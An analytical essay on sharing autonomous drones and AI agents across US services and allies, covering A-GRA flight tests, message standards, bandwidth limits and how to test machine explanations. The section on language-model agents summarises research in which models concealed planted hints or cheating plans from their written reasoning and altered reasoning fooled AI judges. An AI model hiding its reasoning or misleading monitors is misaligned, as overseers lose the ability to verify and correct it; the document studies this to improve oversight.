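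Connecting these systems creates risks. Cloud links are prime targets, and every network that carries the data gives attackers another way in, John Breitenbach of RTI, a company that sells software for joining such systems, told Military Embedded Systems. Access to the Marine Corps' larger network would give Marine units more computing power in the field, but they fear becoming less effective if they lose the connection, according to *Marines’ tech chief unveils latest network, command-and-control effort* (Eckstein, 2024).

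A single supplier can often connect systems fastest, especially if it made them. Military Embedded Systems describes Lockheed Martin software that connects the Navy's Aegis missile defence system, the F-35 fighter, the Army's HIMARS rocket launcher and satellites. Maven, which officials say has replaced several older systems, shows how convenient one tool can be for its users. Problems come later if the company raises its price or is slow to connect a rival's drone. Owning the system may not help much if only the supplier's engineers know how to change it. Dennis D'Angelo, the executive director of the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, said in the center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that the service "can no longer afford to buy closed, proprietary platforms".

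The Air Force's 2025 slides describe a scale that runs from a closed component inside a supplier's closed software to an open component inside a government architecture. One intermediate option is a closed component behind an open interface. The service can then replace the component with one from a competing supplier, but the service and its operators may still be unable to inspect how the component reaches its decisions.

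The Air Force Research Laboratory built the "orchestrator" that passed data between companies' programs in the Air Force's DASH trials. It combines a common interface with a gateway. Kevin McFarland, who leads project management in one of the laboratory's directorates, said that government ownership of the interface "significantly decreases integration bottlenecks", according to ExecutiveGov. The claim is plausible, but ExecutiveGov gives no figures for how long integration took before or after.

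The orchestrator lets the Air Force replace any company's program, but the orchestrator itself is hard to replace, so the Air Force must keep people who can maintain it. Officials designed the framework so that successful programs can move to classified networks. Integration could become harder there, because the DASH crews worked with approximate, unclassified weapons data.

### What the A-GRA flights tested

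The strongest public evidence for a common autonomy interface comes from flights of the Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that mission software from two suppliers had begun semi-autonomous flights through one such interface, A-GRA. RTX Collins's software flew on General Atomics' YFQ-42, and Shield AI's flew on Anduril's YFQ-44. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) based its account on the Air Force's news release.

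Two programs and two aircraft allow four combinations, and the announcement covered only two, so the shared interface could still have had hidden adjustments for each pair. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* reports stronger evidence from press coverage: both programs later flew on both companies' aircraft. In another flight, the YFQ-44 switched from Shield AI's program to Anduril's own in midair.

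Open Arsenal also claims that engineers can move autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". It does not state what work the engineers did beforehand or who measured the time. None of the flights involved a unit that received the aircraft without preparation, as the battalion in the example would.

When an autonomous aircraft switches programs in flight, it may respond differently to the same order, even though it looks the same on the pilot's display. A pilot who has learnt that one program keeps its distance from a threat could misjudge another that closes in. Her display should therefore show which program is controlling the aircraft, and she should know about the change before it takes effect.

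The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center says that separating mission software from flight software permits rapid updates "without impacting airworthiness", the aircraft's legal and technical fitness to fly. Liu and Noble's weaker claim of "reduced airworthiness impacts" is more plausible, because mission software chooses where an aircraft goes, and a change that sends it closer to crewed aircraft may need a new safety review even if its flight controls are unchanged. NATO assumed that regulators would require certification of systems that combine different countries' drones and control stations, and hoped to certify the likely combinations in advance.

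Another demonstration also covered the link between pilot and drone. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, an F-35 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone that stood in for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The tablet ran Bashi, a program by Autonodyne, and sent orders to the drone's autonomy software in the form A-GRA specifies. The system used radio links both within and beyond the line of sight. Airforce Technology reports that the flight lasted 3.5 hours.

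The F-35 stayed on the ground, so the pilot did not have to fly, watch for threats or use a tablet while manoeuvring. These demands make it hard to supervise a drone from a fighter. The account rests largely on Autonodyne's statements and gives no figures for delays, lost messages or refused orders. It is good evidence that one supplier's control program can reach another company's drone through the shared interface, but it provides little evidence about whether a pilot could use the arrangement in combat.

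Services can also use a tablet like this to connect older aircraft. The pilot could command the drone without waiting for Lockheed Martin to rewrite the fighter's displays, and Autonodyne had already demonstrated the same software with the F-22 and F-16. The drawback is that the tablet may disagree with the other cockpit screens. If it and the fighter's main display show the drone in different places, the pilot has to work out which position is newer.

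### Agreements between services and allies

The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps have agreed to share much of the technology for uncrewed combat aircraft. Brigadier General Dale White, then the Air Force's acquisition executive for fighters, said his service works with the other two on communications links, aircraft architecture, autonomy architecture and the ground segment (Defense Daily). Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that the three services later agreed on a common baseline for command and control, communications, autonomy and mission systems.

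The Navy also sought an agreement under which it and the Air Force could control each other's uncrewed jets, DefenseScoop reported. The War Zone's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled* describes control passing back and forth between the two services as a battle requires. This would also require agreed priorities. If a Navy drone is protecting a carrier when an Air Force pilot asks for it, a common baseline allows her order to reach the drone, but commanders must already have decided whether protecting the carrier comes first.

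The services are also moving at different speeds. The Navy is relying on the Air Force to work out how crewed fighters team with drones before the Navy adapts the aircraft for carriers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Eyes ‘Interchangeable’ CCAs with Air Force, Lessons from MQ-25*. This avoids duplicate work, but the Air Force's choices may become fixed before the Navy discovers what carriers need. A-GRA's developers have begun to consider carrier needs, since Liu and Noble list carrier landings at night or in bad weather among the capabilities they are adding.

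The three-service agreement does not include the Army, so it would not settle the battalion's loan. However, Liu and Noble list a flight scenario in which General Atomics ran a version of A-GRA on the Gray Eagle, a drone that the Army flies. The Army's ground robots have had a separate design. *An Open, ROS2, AGVRA-Based Autonomy Software Architecture* (Thomasmeyer, St. John et al., 2020) proposed that Army programme offices require robots to be compatible with one autonomy architecture and supply manufacturers with basic software that met it. If air and ground vehicles follow different architectures, a network that contains both still needs translation between them.

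Allies are attempting similar sharing. The United States gave Australia its reference architecture for combat drones, and Boeing's Glenn Ferguson says that American and Australian pilots will be able to take turns controlling the same MQ-28, an Australian combat drone that his company makes (Trimble, 2026, *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.*). His main evidence is a test in which an MQ-28 fired a missile at a flying target with hardware and software that followed the architecture. The test showed that the interfaces worked on an Australian-owned aircraft, but not that pilots from two countries could exchange control of one. Ferguson also has an interest in selling the aircraft to several countries.

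The Netherlands has also agreed to acquire prototype combat drones with the US Air Force, and the partners plan to develop autonomous capabilities on an open architecture, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development*. Such agreements make sharing possible among countries that buy compatible aircraft, but an ally with a different drone benefits only if the drone's manufacturer adopts the same interfaces.

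NATO's approach requires less of each country. Under Federated Mission Networking, members keep their own networks but follow common requirements, which NATO raises in stages called spirals. Countries test their systems against these requirements at an annual exercise, CWIX. The aim is "day zero interoperability", where forces can work together from the start of an operation. A JAPCC publication argues that shared training matters as much as the technology. The familiarity it creates takes longer to build than a data connection, and it is lost when experienced staff move on.

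### Where integration breaks down

The armed forces and their suppliers publish most accounts of flights that combine several companies' products, and they have little reason to publicise failures. The clearest public admission of trouble concerns UCI, the message standard that was supposed to spare the Air Force from translating between systems. Liu and Noble report that UCI "lacks a common implementation". Individual programmes add their own extensions and then need translators to exchange messages. A diagram in the briefing shows three versions, one labelled "BUFF" (a nickname for the B-52 bomber), with a translator between each pair. Ten versions connected this way would need 45 translators.

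A bomber's engineers may understandably add their own message when the standard lacks one they need, because waiting for a committee could delay the aircraft. Liu and Noble plan to address the resulting incompatibility in UCI 3.0 by requiring a small core set of messages for mission-level command and moving the rest into separate profiles. If the core is too small, much of the useful information will be in profiles that other systems may not support. The developers also plan tools for automatic translation, so they evidently expect different versions to remain in use.

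Suppliers can work to the same specification and still produce software that fails to meet it. For a project on new communications links, five companies each wrote software that had to pass the same 14 conformance tests. In June 2026 Liu and Noble reported that Lockheed Martin's had passed 9, Northrop Grumman's 10, and BAE's and L3Harris's 13 each. RTX claimed all 14, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory had not finished checking that claim. These were unfinished products, and the tests covered only the first of three sets of parameters, but the results show why a supplier's promise of compliance is not enough. Two products that pass every test may also fail to work together if they handle an untested case differently, so forces need to test the pairs they intend to use.

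Software from several suppliers also makes faults harder to trace. Thomasmeyer and colleagues wanted the robot's manufacturer to remain responsible for all its software, including any part the government supplied. A-GRA is designed to let one company build the aircraft and another write the program that directs it. If a borrowed drone turns the wrong way, the mission software may have chosen a bad route, the flight software may have followed a good route badly, or a gateway may have changed the order. Each supplier can correctly report that its own part passed its tests. The lending and borrowing units should therefore agree before the loan who will collect the records from every part, and which of them can ground the drone while engineers look for the fault.

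## What happens to transparency across service boundaries and weak links?

When an Army battalion borrows a Navy drone, the drone's report on what it is doing may pass through a message format, a security gateway, a radio link and an unfamiliar display before a soldier reads it. The reasons for its actions and the uncertainty can be lost at any of these steps, and the message that arrives will still look complete. Fuller reports would help, but weak links can carry little data, and every transmission can help an enemy find the drone.

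### What drops out on the way

Suppose the drone spots a vehicle behind the ridge. Its software classifies the vehicle as probably a rocket launcher because of a long tube on the roof, but the camera angle is poor and it could be a crane truck. The ship's operators can see all of this on their own screen.

If the ship forwards the report in Cursor on Target, the battalion receives much less information. *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target* (Butler, 2005) describes a basic message with only 12 required attributes. Every sender must give a margin of error for the reported position, and a sender that does not know the margin enters 9,999,999 metres.

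The basic message has no field for how sure the drone is that the vehicle is a launcher. Butler, who devised the format, left this out because he thought a single figure would mislead. For example, he is 98 per cent sure that the plant outside his office is a tree, 90 per cent sure that it is an oak and 70 per cent sure that it is a red oak. He planned to put confidence in an optional extension if anyone needed it, and as of 2005 nobody had. The drone could express doubt by reporting only "vehicle", since the format allows general labels, but then the battalion would not learn that it might be facing a launcher.

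Even the position loses detail, because the format adds the object's size to the location error to give a single radius. A radius of 30 metres could mean a large building at a known point or a small truck that may be 25 metres from where the map shows it. Butler chose this for simplicity and had never seen a system that needed the two figures separately, but a soldier deciding where to point a camera might need them.

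Butler also left out any identity more specific than the object's type, because people usually want a name only to infer something else from it. For example, they may expect a special forces unit to carry a laser designator, and he would rather report the designator directly. But nobody can list in advance every fact that a name might reveal. If the battalion knew which program had labelled the vehicle, it could ask the Navy whether that program confuses cranes with launchers.

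Newer standards do not guarantee a fuller account. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) covers both orders and reports on the situation, but its public overview does not mention reasons or uncertainty. Programmes may adopt only the messages they need, and many fields are optional, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *OAM Brochure*. A machine can therefore comply with the standard and still leave blank a field that an operator needs. Dstl's *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, a British standard for autonomous sensors, divides messages into start-up messages, routine reports, alerts, tasks and acknowledgements. An explanation would have to be included in one of these.

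A service that buys or borrows machines should therefore specify which explanatory fields the supplier must fill. Gateways should also mark any information they drop. A note such as "confidence not translated" takes a few bytes and warns the soldier that the ship's operators know more than she does.

### When the words arrive but the meaning does not

"High confidence" may mean different things in different systems. One system might use the phrase for labels that were right at least 95 per cent of the time in tests, and another for labels that were right 75 per cent of the time. The Naval Postgraduate School's *simpleType dadmRiskElementNames*, a list of risk questions about autonomous systems, includes the question of whether all parties use the same metrics when they analyse confidence levels.

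Preece and Cerutti want people and machines in a coalition to share a minimum common language that can convey uncertainty. A number alone would not be enough, because it may come from tests in conditions unlike the user's. For example, a battalion on a foggy coast would find "right 8 times in 10, tested over desert in daylight" more useful than "80 per cent".

Security classification can remove the reasons for an identification altogether. JAPCC acknowledges that national restrictions on sharing make operations less effective. If the Navy identified the launcher partly from an intercepted radio signal, the gateway may pass on the label and delete the source. The battalion may then receive a second report from an ally who heard the same signal, and count it as independent confirmation.

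Preece and Cerutti describe a case in which a missing source would change the meaning of a report. Software monitoring a marketplace's security cameras detects what looks like violence. The system then retrieves audio from nearby sensors and finds rhythmic chanting, which shows that the crowd is performing a local dance. If the country that owned the microphones refused to share the audio, its allies would see only the apparent violence.

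Some of this loss is avoidable. The gateway could replace the secret source with a neutral description, such as "one source, not visual, ten minutes old", and a code that lets software recognise when two reports share an origin. Security officers may object to the code, because an enemy who collected enough codes could learn how often a source reports, but the description alone would still help.

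The display may also suit someone with different training from the person using it. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Air Force system for defending bases against small drones. The system ranks the permitted responses to each drone but does not explain why others are unavailable. An operator who knows the base's rules of engagement may guess the reason, while someone on loan from another service may think the software has failed. The system can also act by itself in certain conditions, which confuses operators who do not know them.

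Preece and Cerutti propose that software package its explanations in layers and let each recipient open the ones she needs. One layer shows which features of the data produced the result, another shows why they support the conclusion, and a third gives grounds for confidence, such as evidence that the software considered alternatives. A soldier could read the conclusion first while an auditor opened everything. MITRE (2009) explored a similar structure for military messages, with a short digest in a common format attached to a detailed payload. Systems that could not read the payload could still read the digest. But the layers make messages larger, and a weak link may not have the bandwidth to carry them.

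### How much fits on a weak link?

Suppose forty machines share a radio link with a capacity of 50 kilobits a second (all figures here are invented). Each sends a 100-byte report of its position, task and condition every second. At eight bits to a byte, the reports need 40 × 100 × 8 = 32,000 bits, or 32 kilobits, a second, which is within the link's capacity.

A full account with reasons, predictions and uncertainty might take 1,000 bytes. If every machine sent one each second, the accounts would need 320 kilobits a second, more than six times what the link can carry. Sending one every 20 seconds would cut that to 16 kilobits a second. With the status reports, the total would be 48 kilobits a second, which just fits.

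The margin is too small for real use. On an ordinary internet connection, addressing information adds at least 28 bytes to each message, which would raise the total to about 57 kilobits a second and overload the link. Sending the status reports every two seconds would reduce the total to about 37 kilobits a second, but encryption, repeated messages and interference would use some of the remaining capacity.

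An account that arrives every 20 seconds can also be out of date. If a drone changes its plan just after sending one, the operator sees it turn, but the screen shows the old reasons for almost 20 seconds. At 30 metres a second, the drone flies nearly 600 metres in that time.

### Does watching a machine put it at risk?

Hepworth and colleagues, who want commanders to direct machines by stating their intent, argue that constant observation and readiness to intervene give an adversary more ways to attack. A machine that depends on a permanent, high-capacity link fails when an enemy jams that link. An enemy with direction-finding equipment can also use the radio signals that carry the reports to locate the sender. In the example, each machine transmits 3,600 status reports an hour. If it instead sent one a minute, plus an account of any change to its plan, it might transmit about 70 times an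 hour.

The content of an account is also sensitive. An enemy who captured a terminal and read the patrol boat's fog forecast would know when to slip past its camera. A status report with only the boat's position would reveal less.

The reply is that nobody can correct a machine they cannot observe. If forty drones run the same software and it mistakes crane trucks for launchers, they will repeat the mistake until someone notices. The mission may also change after the machine sets out, for example if friendly troops move into the area it is searching. Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this, since they expect a machine's decisions to remain observable and open to verification. In their ambulance story, the commander learns of the unauthorised detour while it is under way.

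The disagreement is mostly about how often a machine should report. Hepworth and colleagues give no measurements of the added risk, but it must vary with the enemy. Frequent reports add little risk against a militia without direction-finding equipment, but they may be fatal against an army that can aim artillery at a radio signal. The commander should therefore set the reporting rate for each mission.

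A drone can receive and obey a commander's broadcast order to return without transmitting. But the commander will not know whether the drone received the order, and without its reports she may not realise that it needs one.

### What to send, store or settle in advance

Several remedies reduce the traffic. The table shows them applied to the forty machines, whose status reports leave 18 kilobits a second spare. Its figures exclude addressing information.

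| Remedy | Extra load during the mission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account every 20 seconds | 16 kilobits a second | Reasons can be 20 seconds old |
| Account only when the plan changes | About 1 kilobit a second on average | Many machines may change plans at once |
| Model of the machine at the operator's station | 16 kilobits a second for 50 bytes of inputs every second | The model may not match the machine |
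| Explanation before and after the mission | None | Cannot cover surprises |
| Agreed limits for a machine that is cut off | None | Nobody can change them once the link fails |

If machines send accounts only when their plans change, and each plan changes about once every five minutes, the accounts add little traffic and reach the operator within a second or so. But an air-raid warning could make all forty machines replan at once. Their accounts would then take about 18 seconds to get through, almost as long as the worst delay with regular accounts. The network should send the most urgent accounts first, such as one from an armed drone that has chosen a new target.

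The operator also has to be able to tell "no change" from "no contact". Regular status reports solve this if each includes a one-byte plan number. When the screen shows that a drone is on plan 7 but the latest explanation describes plan 6, the operator knows that the explanation is out of date.

**Local models.** The operator's station could hold a copy of the drone's planning software. The drone would send only the facts it used, such as fuel, visibility and closed areas, and the station would work out the reasons. In the example, this updates the reasons every second, using the same capacity as sending a full account every 20 seconds. If the link fails, the station can still estimate what the drone is likely to do. The swarm study mentioned earlier gives some experimental support for a simpler version, in which the display predicted positions to make up for delayed communications.

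A copy of the drone's software is hard to get and to keep current. Under the Air Force's Open Mission Systems standard, contractors must disclose their products' external interfaces but not their inner workings, according to AFRL. A supplier might still agree to provide a sealed program that runs on the borrower's station without revealing its code. If the drone then received an update, or switched to another company's software in midair as one test aircraft has done, the station would show convincing reasons for decisions the drone was not making. Each status report should therefore identify the drone's software version, and the station should stop showing reasons when that version differs from its own.

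**Before and after the mission.** Barber and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on what operators see during a task, when they have least time to read and learn. They propose spreading transparency across training, a briefing, the mission and a review. Training would explain what the machine is for and how it works, the briefing would cover how it will handle the coming task, and the review would examine what it did at particular moments so that operators can correct their understanding.

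Briefing operators before a mission suits weak links because much of what they need to know does not change during the mission. The briefing can cover rules of engagement, known weaknesses and the conditions under which a machine acts by itself. The operator of the counter-drone system would then know why a response was unavailable. The machine would have to transmit only what nobody could have known beforehand, such as a new obstacle.

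Barber and colleagues propose testing this with six groups. One would have transparency in all four phases, one would have it in none, and the other four would each lack it in one phase. They report no results, so it is unclear how much a briefing can replace explanations during a mission. Their design also repeats the briefing, mission and review several times to see how trust develops. A battalion that borrows a drone for an hour goes through the sequence only once, and what its soldiers learn in the review helps the next borrower only if someone passes it on.

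A common record would make that easier. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Schema AVCL.1.0.xsd* defines a command language for autonomous vehicles that can hold data from before, during and after a mission in one format. The Navy could attach the battalion's review to the drone's file, and the next unit would see it in the briefing.

If the link fails completely, the operator can rely only on what she and the machine agreed beforehand. When the ambulance vehicle could not contact the commander, it took a longer detour than its orders allowed. Hepworth and colleagues present this as a fail-safe in which the vehicle relaxes some of its constraints to serve the commander's wider aim.

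That rule is dangerous if an enemy can jam the link, because jamming would then give the machine more freedom, which the enemy might use to draw a drone out of its assigned area. It is safer to keep the limits the same, or tighten them, when contact is lost. A commander can write exceptions into the order, for example by allowing the ambulance a 10 per cent delay if she has not answered within 30 seconds. If the machine passes part of its task to another machine, which Hepworth and colleagues expect to become possible, the same limits must apply to the second machine.

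Both sides also need to know when the limits apply. A link can fail in one direction, so the operator still sees the drone's reports but the drone no longer receives her orders. She may believe she is still in control. If each status report includes the time of the last order the drone received, she can see that her latest order did not arrive.

The network also needs a rule for what machines send first when they reconnect. If the forty machines lost contact for an hour and each stored 12 accounts, they would have 480 to send, which would take more than three and a half minutes over the spare capacity. Each machine should first report its position, current plan and any limit it exceeded. The rest can wait until the link is quiet or the machine is back at base.

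## How can anyone check that a machine's account of itself is true?

A machine's explanation can reach the operator complete and on time and still be false. The patrol boat in the earlier example gave a fog forecast as its reason for proposing to move closer to the harbour. If its software would have proposed the same move with a clear forecast, fog was not the reason, even though the explanation sounds sensible.

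An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and persuasive if people accept it. A table of numerical weights may be faithful but convince nobody, and everyone may believe a fluent paragraph about fog that misreports the cause. An explanation can also be faithful when the machine relied on bad information. If an autonomous boat relied on an out-of-date forecast and its explanation reports this, the operator can catch the error by checking the weather, whereas an unfaithful explanation would lead her to check the wrong thing.

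Engineers can test faithfulness by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose the boat's software proposes the move in 18 of 20 runs with fog in the forecast (all figures here are invented). The engineers then repeat the runs, changing only the forecast to clear. If the software now proposes the move in 3 runs, the forecast matters, but if it still does so in 17, the forecast hardly matters. The test can mislead when either of two reasons would be enough alone. If the tide would also have sent the boat to the channel, removing the fog changes nothing, even if the software used the forecast. The engineers would have to remove each reason separately and then both together.

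### From written rules to language models

Military decision support software dates from the 1970s and at first relied on elaborate decision trees, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Such a program can list the rules it applied, such as "if the camera can cover the channel but not the outer loop, propose the channel". Those rules produced the output, so an explanation that lists them has little room to be wrong. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, credit rule-based systems with high interpretability for this kind of reason. The explanation can still mislead if the display shows three of forty rules and leaves out the decisive one.

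Developers have since turned to models that learn from data. Nobody writes the steps these models follow, so a separate method has to estimate which parts of the input affected the output, and the estimate may be poor. Wood and Rebera distinguish between models that are too large for anyone to examine in practice and models that nobody could understand even in principle. They consider virtually all systems trained on large datasets opaque in both ways.

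The explanation of an output may come from a different program than the one that produced it. Palantir says users of its MetaConstellation platform, which combines satellite, radar and other data, can ask in plain English for clarification of an output. If an image model labelled a vehicle and a language model answers a question about the label, the answer describes a decision the language model did not make.

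Language-model agents widen the gap further. An agent is a language model with software that lets it query databases, run other programs and keep notes. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. Park and colleagues also cite reports that Anthropic's language model Claude has helped analyse intelligence and rank potential targets within Maven.

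Agents can write out their reasoning for an operator in ordinary sentences, but the model generates those sentences in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what determined the action. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that models often used a planted hint to answer a question without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers found in the same year that penalising a model for writing down plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and go on cheating. Written reasoning is worth reading because it often reveals problems, but finding no problem in it is only weak evidence that none exists.

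A machine's account of itself can also mislead software used to check it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe an experiment in which language models judged the work of agents. Changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

The software around the model can log which databases the agent queried, what they returned and what the agent did next. This log is more dependable than the agent's own explanation, and a display should keep the two separate so that the operator can see which parts she can verify.

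### A shared picture for a naval task group

Richard and colleagues published their paper in August 2026 through a programme run by Arcadia Impact. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and asked how much confidence these practices can justify in agents used for command and control. They concluded that the practices do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that better methods could support narrower claims. They inferred the weaknesses from the nature of agents, not from tests, and they note that classified programmes may already have solved some of them.

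They judge command and control by eight criteria.

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Information quality | Whether the picture of the situation is accurate, complete and relevant |
| Situational awareness | Whether the commander's understanding is accurate and current |
| Understanding | Whether people interpret the implications correctly |
| Shared awareness | Whether different watches, levels of command and partners have a consistent picture |
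| Decision quality | Whether decisions are appropriate and correct |
| Decision timeliness | Whether people decide within the time required |
| Synchronisation | Whether actions and resources fit together |
| Calibrated trust and oversight | Whether reliance matches performance, so that operators can override the system |

In one scenario, software maintains a picture of the area around a group of warships. It combines surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine sonar and reports from allies, and it chooses which of them to query next to fill gaps, so it also has to judge where the gaps are. If it never queries one ship's radar, its report that the picture is complete may be wrong even though it recorded every step accurately. Errors can also be hard to trace in testing. If the software consults different sources in bad weather, testers cannot easily tell whether an error came from the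 weather or from the change of sources.

The software passes its picture of the situation from one watch to the next without separating what sensors observed from what it inferred. Suppose that radar loses a contact at 02:00, and the software infers that it is a fishing boat still heading north. The officer who takes over at 06:00 sees a fishing boat heading north, although no sensor has detected it for four hours. The handover improves shared awareness because both watches have the same picture, but it harms calibrated trust because the new officer cannot tell which parts to doubt.

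The inference also stays in the software's memory and affects what it does next. Forces normally retest software after a declared update, but storing an inference doesn't change the version number, so nothing prompts a new test.

### Ten claims and the tests for them

An assurance case, the formal argument that a system is fit for use, consists of claims, evidence and reasoning that connects the two. Richard and colleagues propose ten claims narrow enough for testers to support.

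| Claim | Proposed test or safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a defined job in stated conditions | Sample scenarios from those conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do | An enemy can change the conditions |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Score each step as well as the result | Slow for people, unreliable for AI judges |
| Rules block dangerous actions before they take effect | Software that compares each action with the rules | Broad mission goals are hard to turn into precise rules |
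| Testers can tell real change from normal variation | Repeat the same task many times, then monitor for departures | Good averages can hide unstable steps |
| Testers can find what caused a change | Logs, replays of recorded runs, altered memories | Logs show what the agent used, not what changed its behaviour |
| Corrections reach every conclusion that depends on them | Trace and repair the conclusions drawn from a false item | Damage builds up before every copy changes |
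| Agents work together as separate tests predict | Test the whole group in different arrangements | The number of arrangements grows quickly |
| Testers can inspect messages between agents | Distort messages and follow the effects | Common message standards are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Plant known faults where one agent hands work to another | Checks may miss a well-formed message with false content |
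| Testers can detect unplanned group behaviour | Monitor how the agents coordinate | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

Testers can apply the fog test to an agent's memory by changing one remembered item, keeping everything else the same and comparing the results. In the warship example, they would delete the 02:00 inference and generate the morning picture again. If the fishing boat is still on the map, something else is keeping it there. This test requires knowing where each remembered item came from, which developers rarely record.

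Forces could also keep a frozen copy of the software version that passed its tests and periodically feed it a sample of the live data. If the copy's picture differs from that of the version in service, accumulated memory is the likely cause, though testers must first know how much two runs of the same version vary. This variation can be large. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the systems' run-to-run variation.

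Testing agents one at a time is also weak evidence of how they will behave as a group. In an experiment on ordinary language models, an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either one alone.

A group of agents can mislead a commander even if each explains itself faithfully. Suppose three agents plan supplies, strikes and surveillance, and a fourth program merges their plans. Each plan is sound but assumes a different timetable, so the merged plan fails. A commander who read all three explanations would find the fault only if each included the timetable it assumed.

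### Planting errors to test the operator

None of the ten claims covers whether an operator can supervise the agents. Richard and colleagues leave this out because testing it requires experiments on people, which their sources did not include, and because testers must know how well a system normally performs before they can judge whether an operator relies on it appropriately. Without criteria for supervision, they write, the promise of human oversight "rests on the presence of an operator rather than on evidence".

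The comparison suggested earlier for the Air Force's DASH trials, with the same software, different displays and errors planted in the plans, would measure part of this. Testers should plant errors in the explanations too, because most experiments have given participants true reasons. They would then need three figures for each display:

- how often operators reject a bad plan that comes with a faithful explanation
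- how often they reject a bad plan that comes with a convincing false one
- how often they reject a good plan

If a fuller display raises the first figure but lowers the second, it helps only when the machine's account is true. A service would then need strong evidence that the account is faithful before issuing that display.

Such a trial needs many cases. If an operator catches all 30 planted errors, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that she misses fewer than about one in ten. The errors also have to be rare, because people look harder for mistakes when they expect many. If one recommendation in 100 contains a planted error, 30 errors require 3,000 recommendations, which would take 50 hours at one a minute. Testers could divide the work among a crew, but they would then learn the crew's average miss rate and little about any one member.

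Approval rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Richard and colleagues point out that operators approve more both when the software improves and when approval becomes routine, and therefore want services to record rejections and the reasons for them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance.

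One worked example is an imaginary program that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. It draws on a 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. If the program's advice keeps changing or takes too long to understand, controllers may ignore it or follow it without understanding it. A sudden fall in how often they accept the advice could reveal the first habit, and a sudden rise could reveal the second. Neither change would show whether the advice was right, so planted errors are still necessary.

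### What official rules ask

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest public version appears to have taken effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 directive. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These clauses do not set a test for whether a reason the system displays is the real one.

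The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. That policy required new autonomous weapons to pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption, such as the one for cyber weapons. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for the review and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits. The department's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) confirms that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must still use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Because the directive covers weapon systems, programs that only recommend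 targets fall largely outside it.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which it has not released. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If people move from starting actions to monitoring them, they will depend more on the machine's account, because they will know less about how each action began.

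*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. The pending update was therefore due in early September.

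NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes explainability and traceability among its principles of responsible use, and says that AI applications should be appropriately understandable. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and requires designers to build in the means to achieve it. Neither principle specifies how much understanding is appropriate, so the people who test a particular system have to decide.

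### Can practised judgment make up for opacity?

Wood and Rebera argue that experienced people can use opaque systems responsibly in some cases. Skilled soldiers recognise what matters in a situation without being able to state a rule for it. For example, a targeting program may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, while a person notices that he is bathing and hesitates. Wood and Rebera think that people can apply the same perception to the machine and learn the signs that it is near the limit of its ability. An operator with this skill judges the machine by its behaviour, so the truth of its explanations matters less.

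The objection is that people acquire such judgment only if they learn of their mistakes and the machine stays much the same. An operator who approves a strike on a suspected rocket launcher may never learn that it was a crane truck. Retraining the machine can make her experience out of date, and the warship example shows that an agent's memory can do the same without an update to warn her. Practised judgment is therefore a more convincing check on a fixed system that gives quick feedback, such as a gun that either hits or misses an incoming missile, than on an agent that advises on plans and remembers earlier ones.

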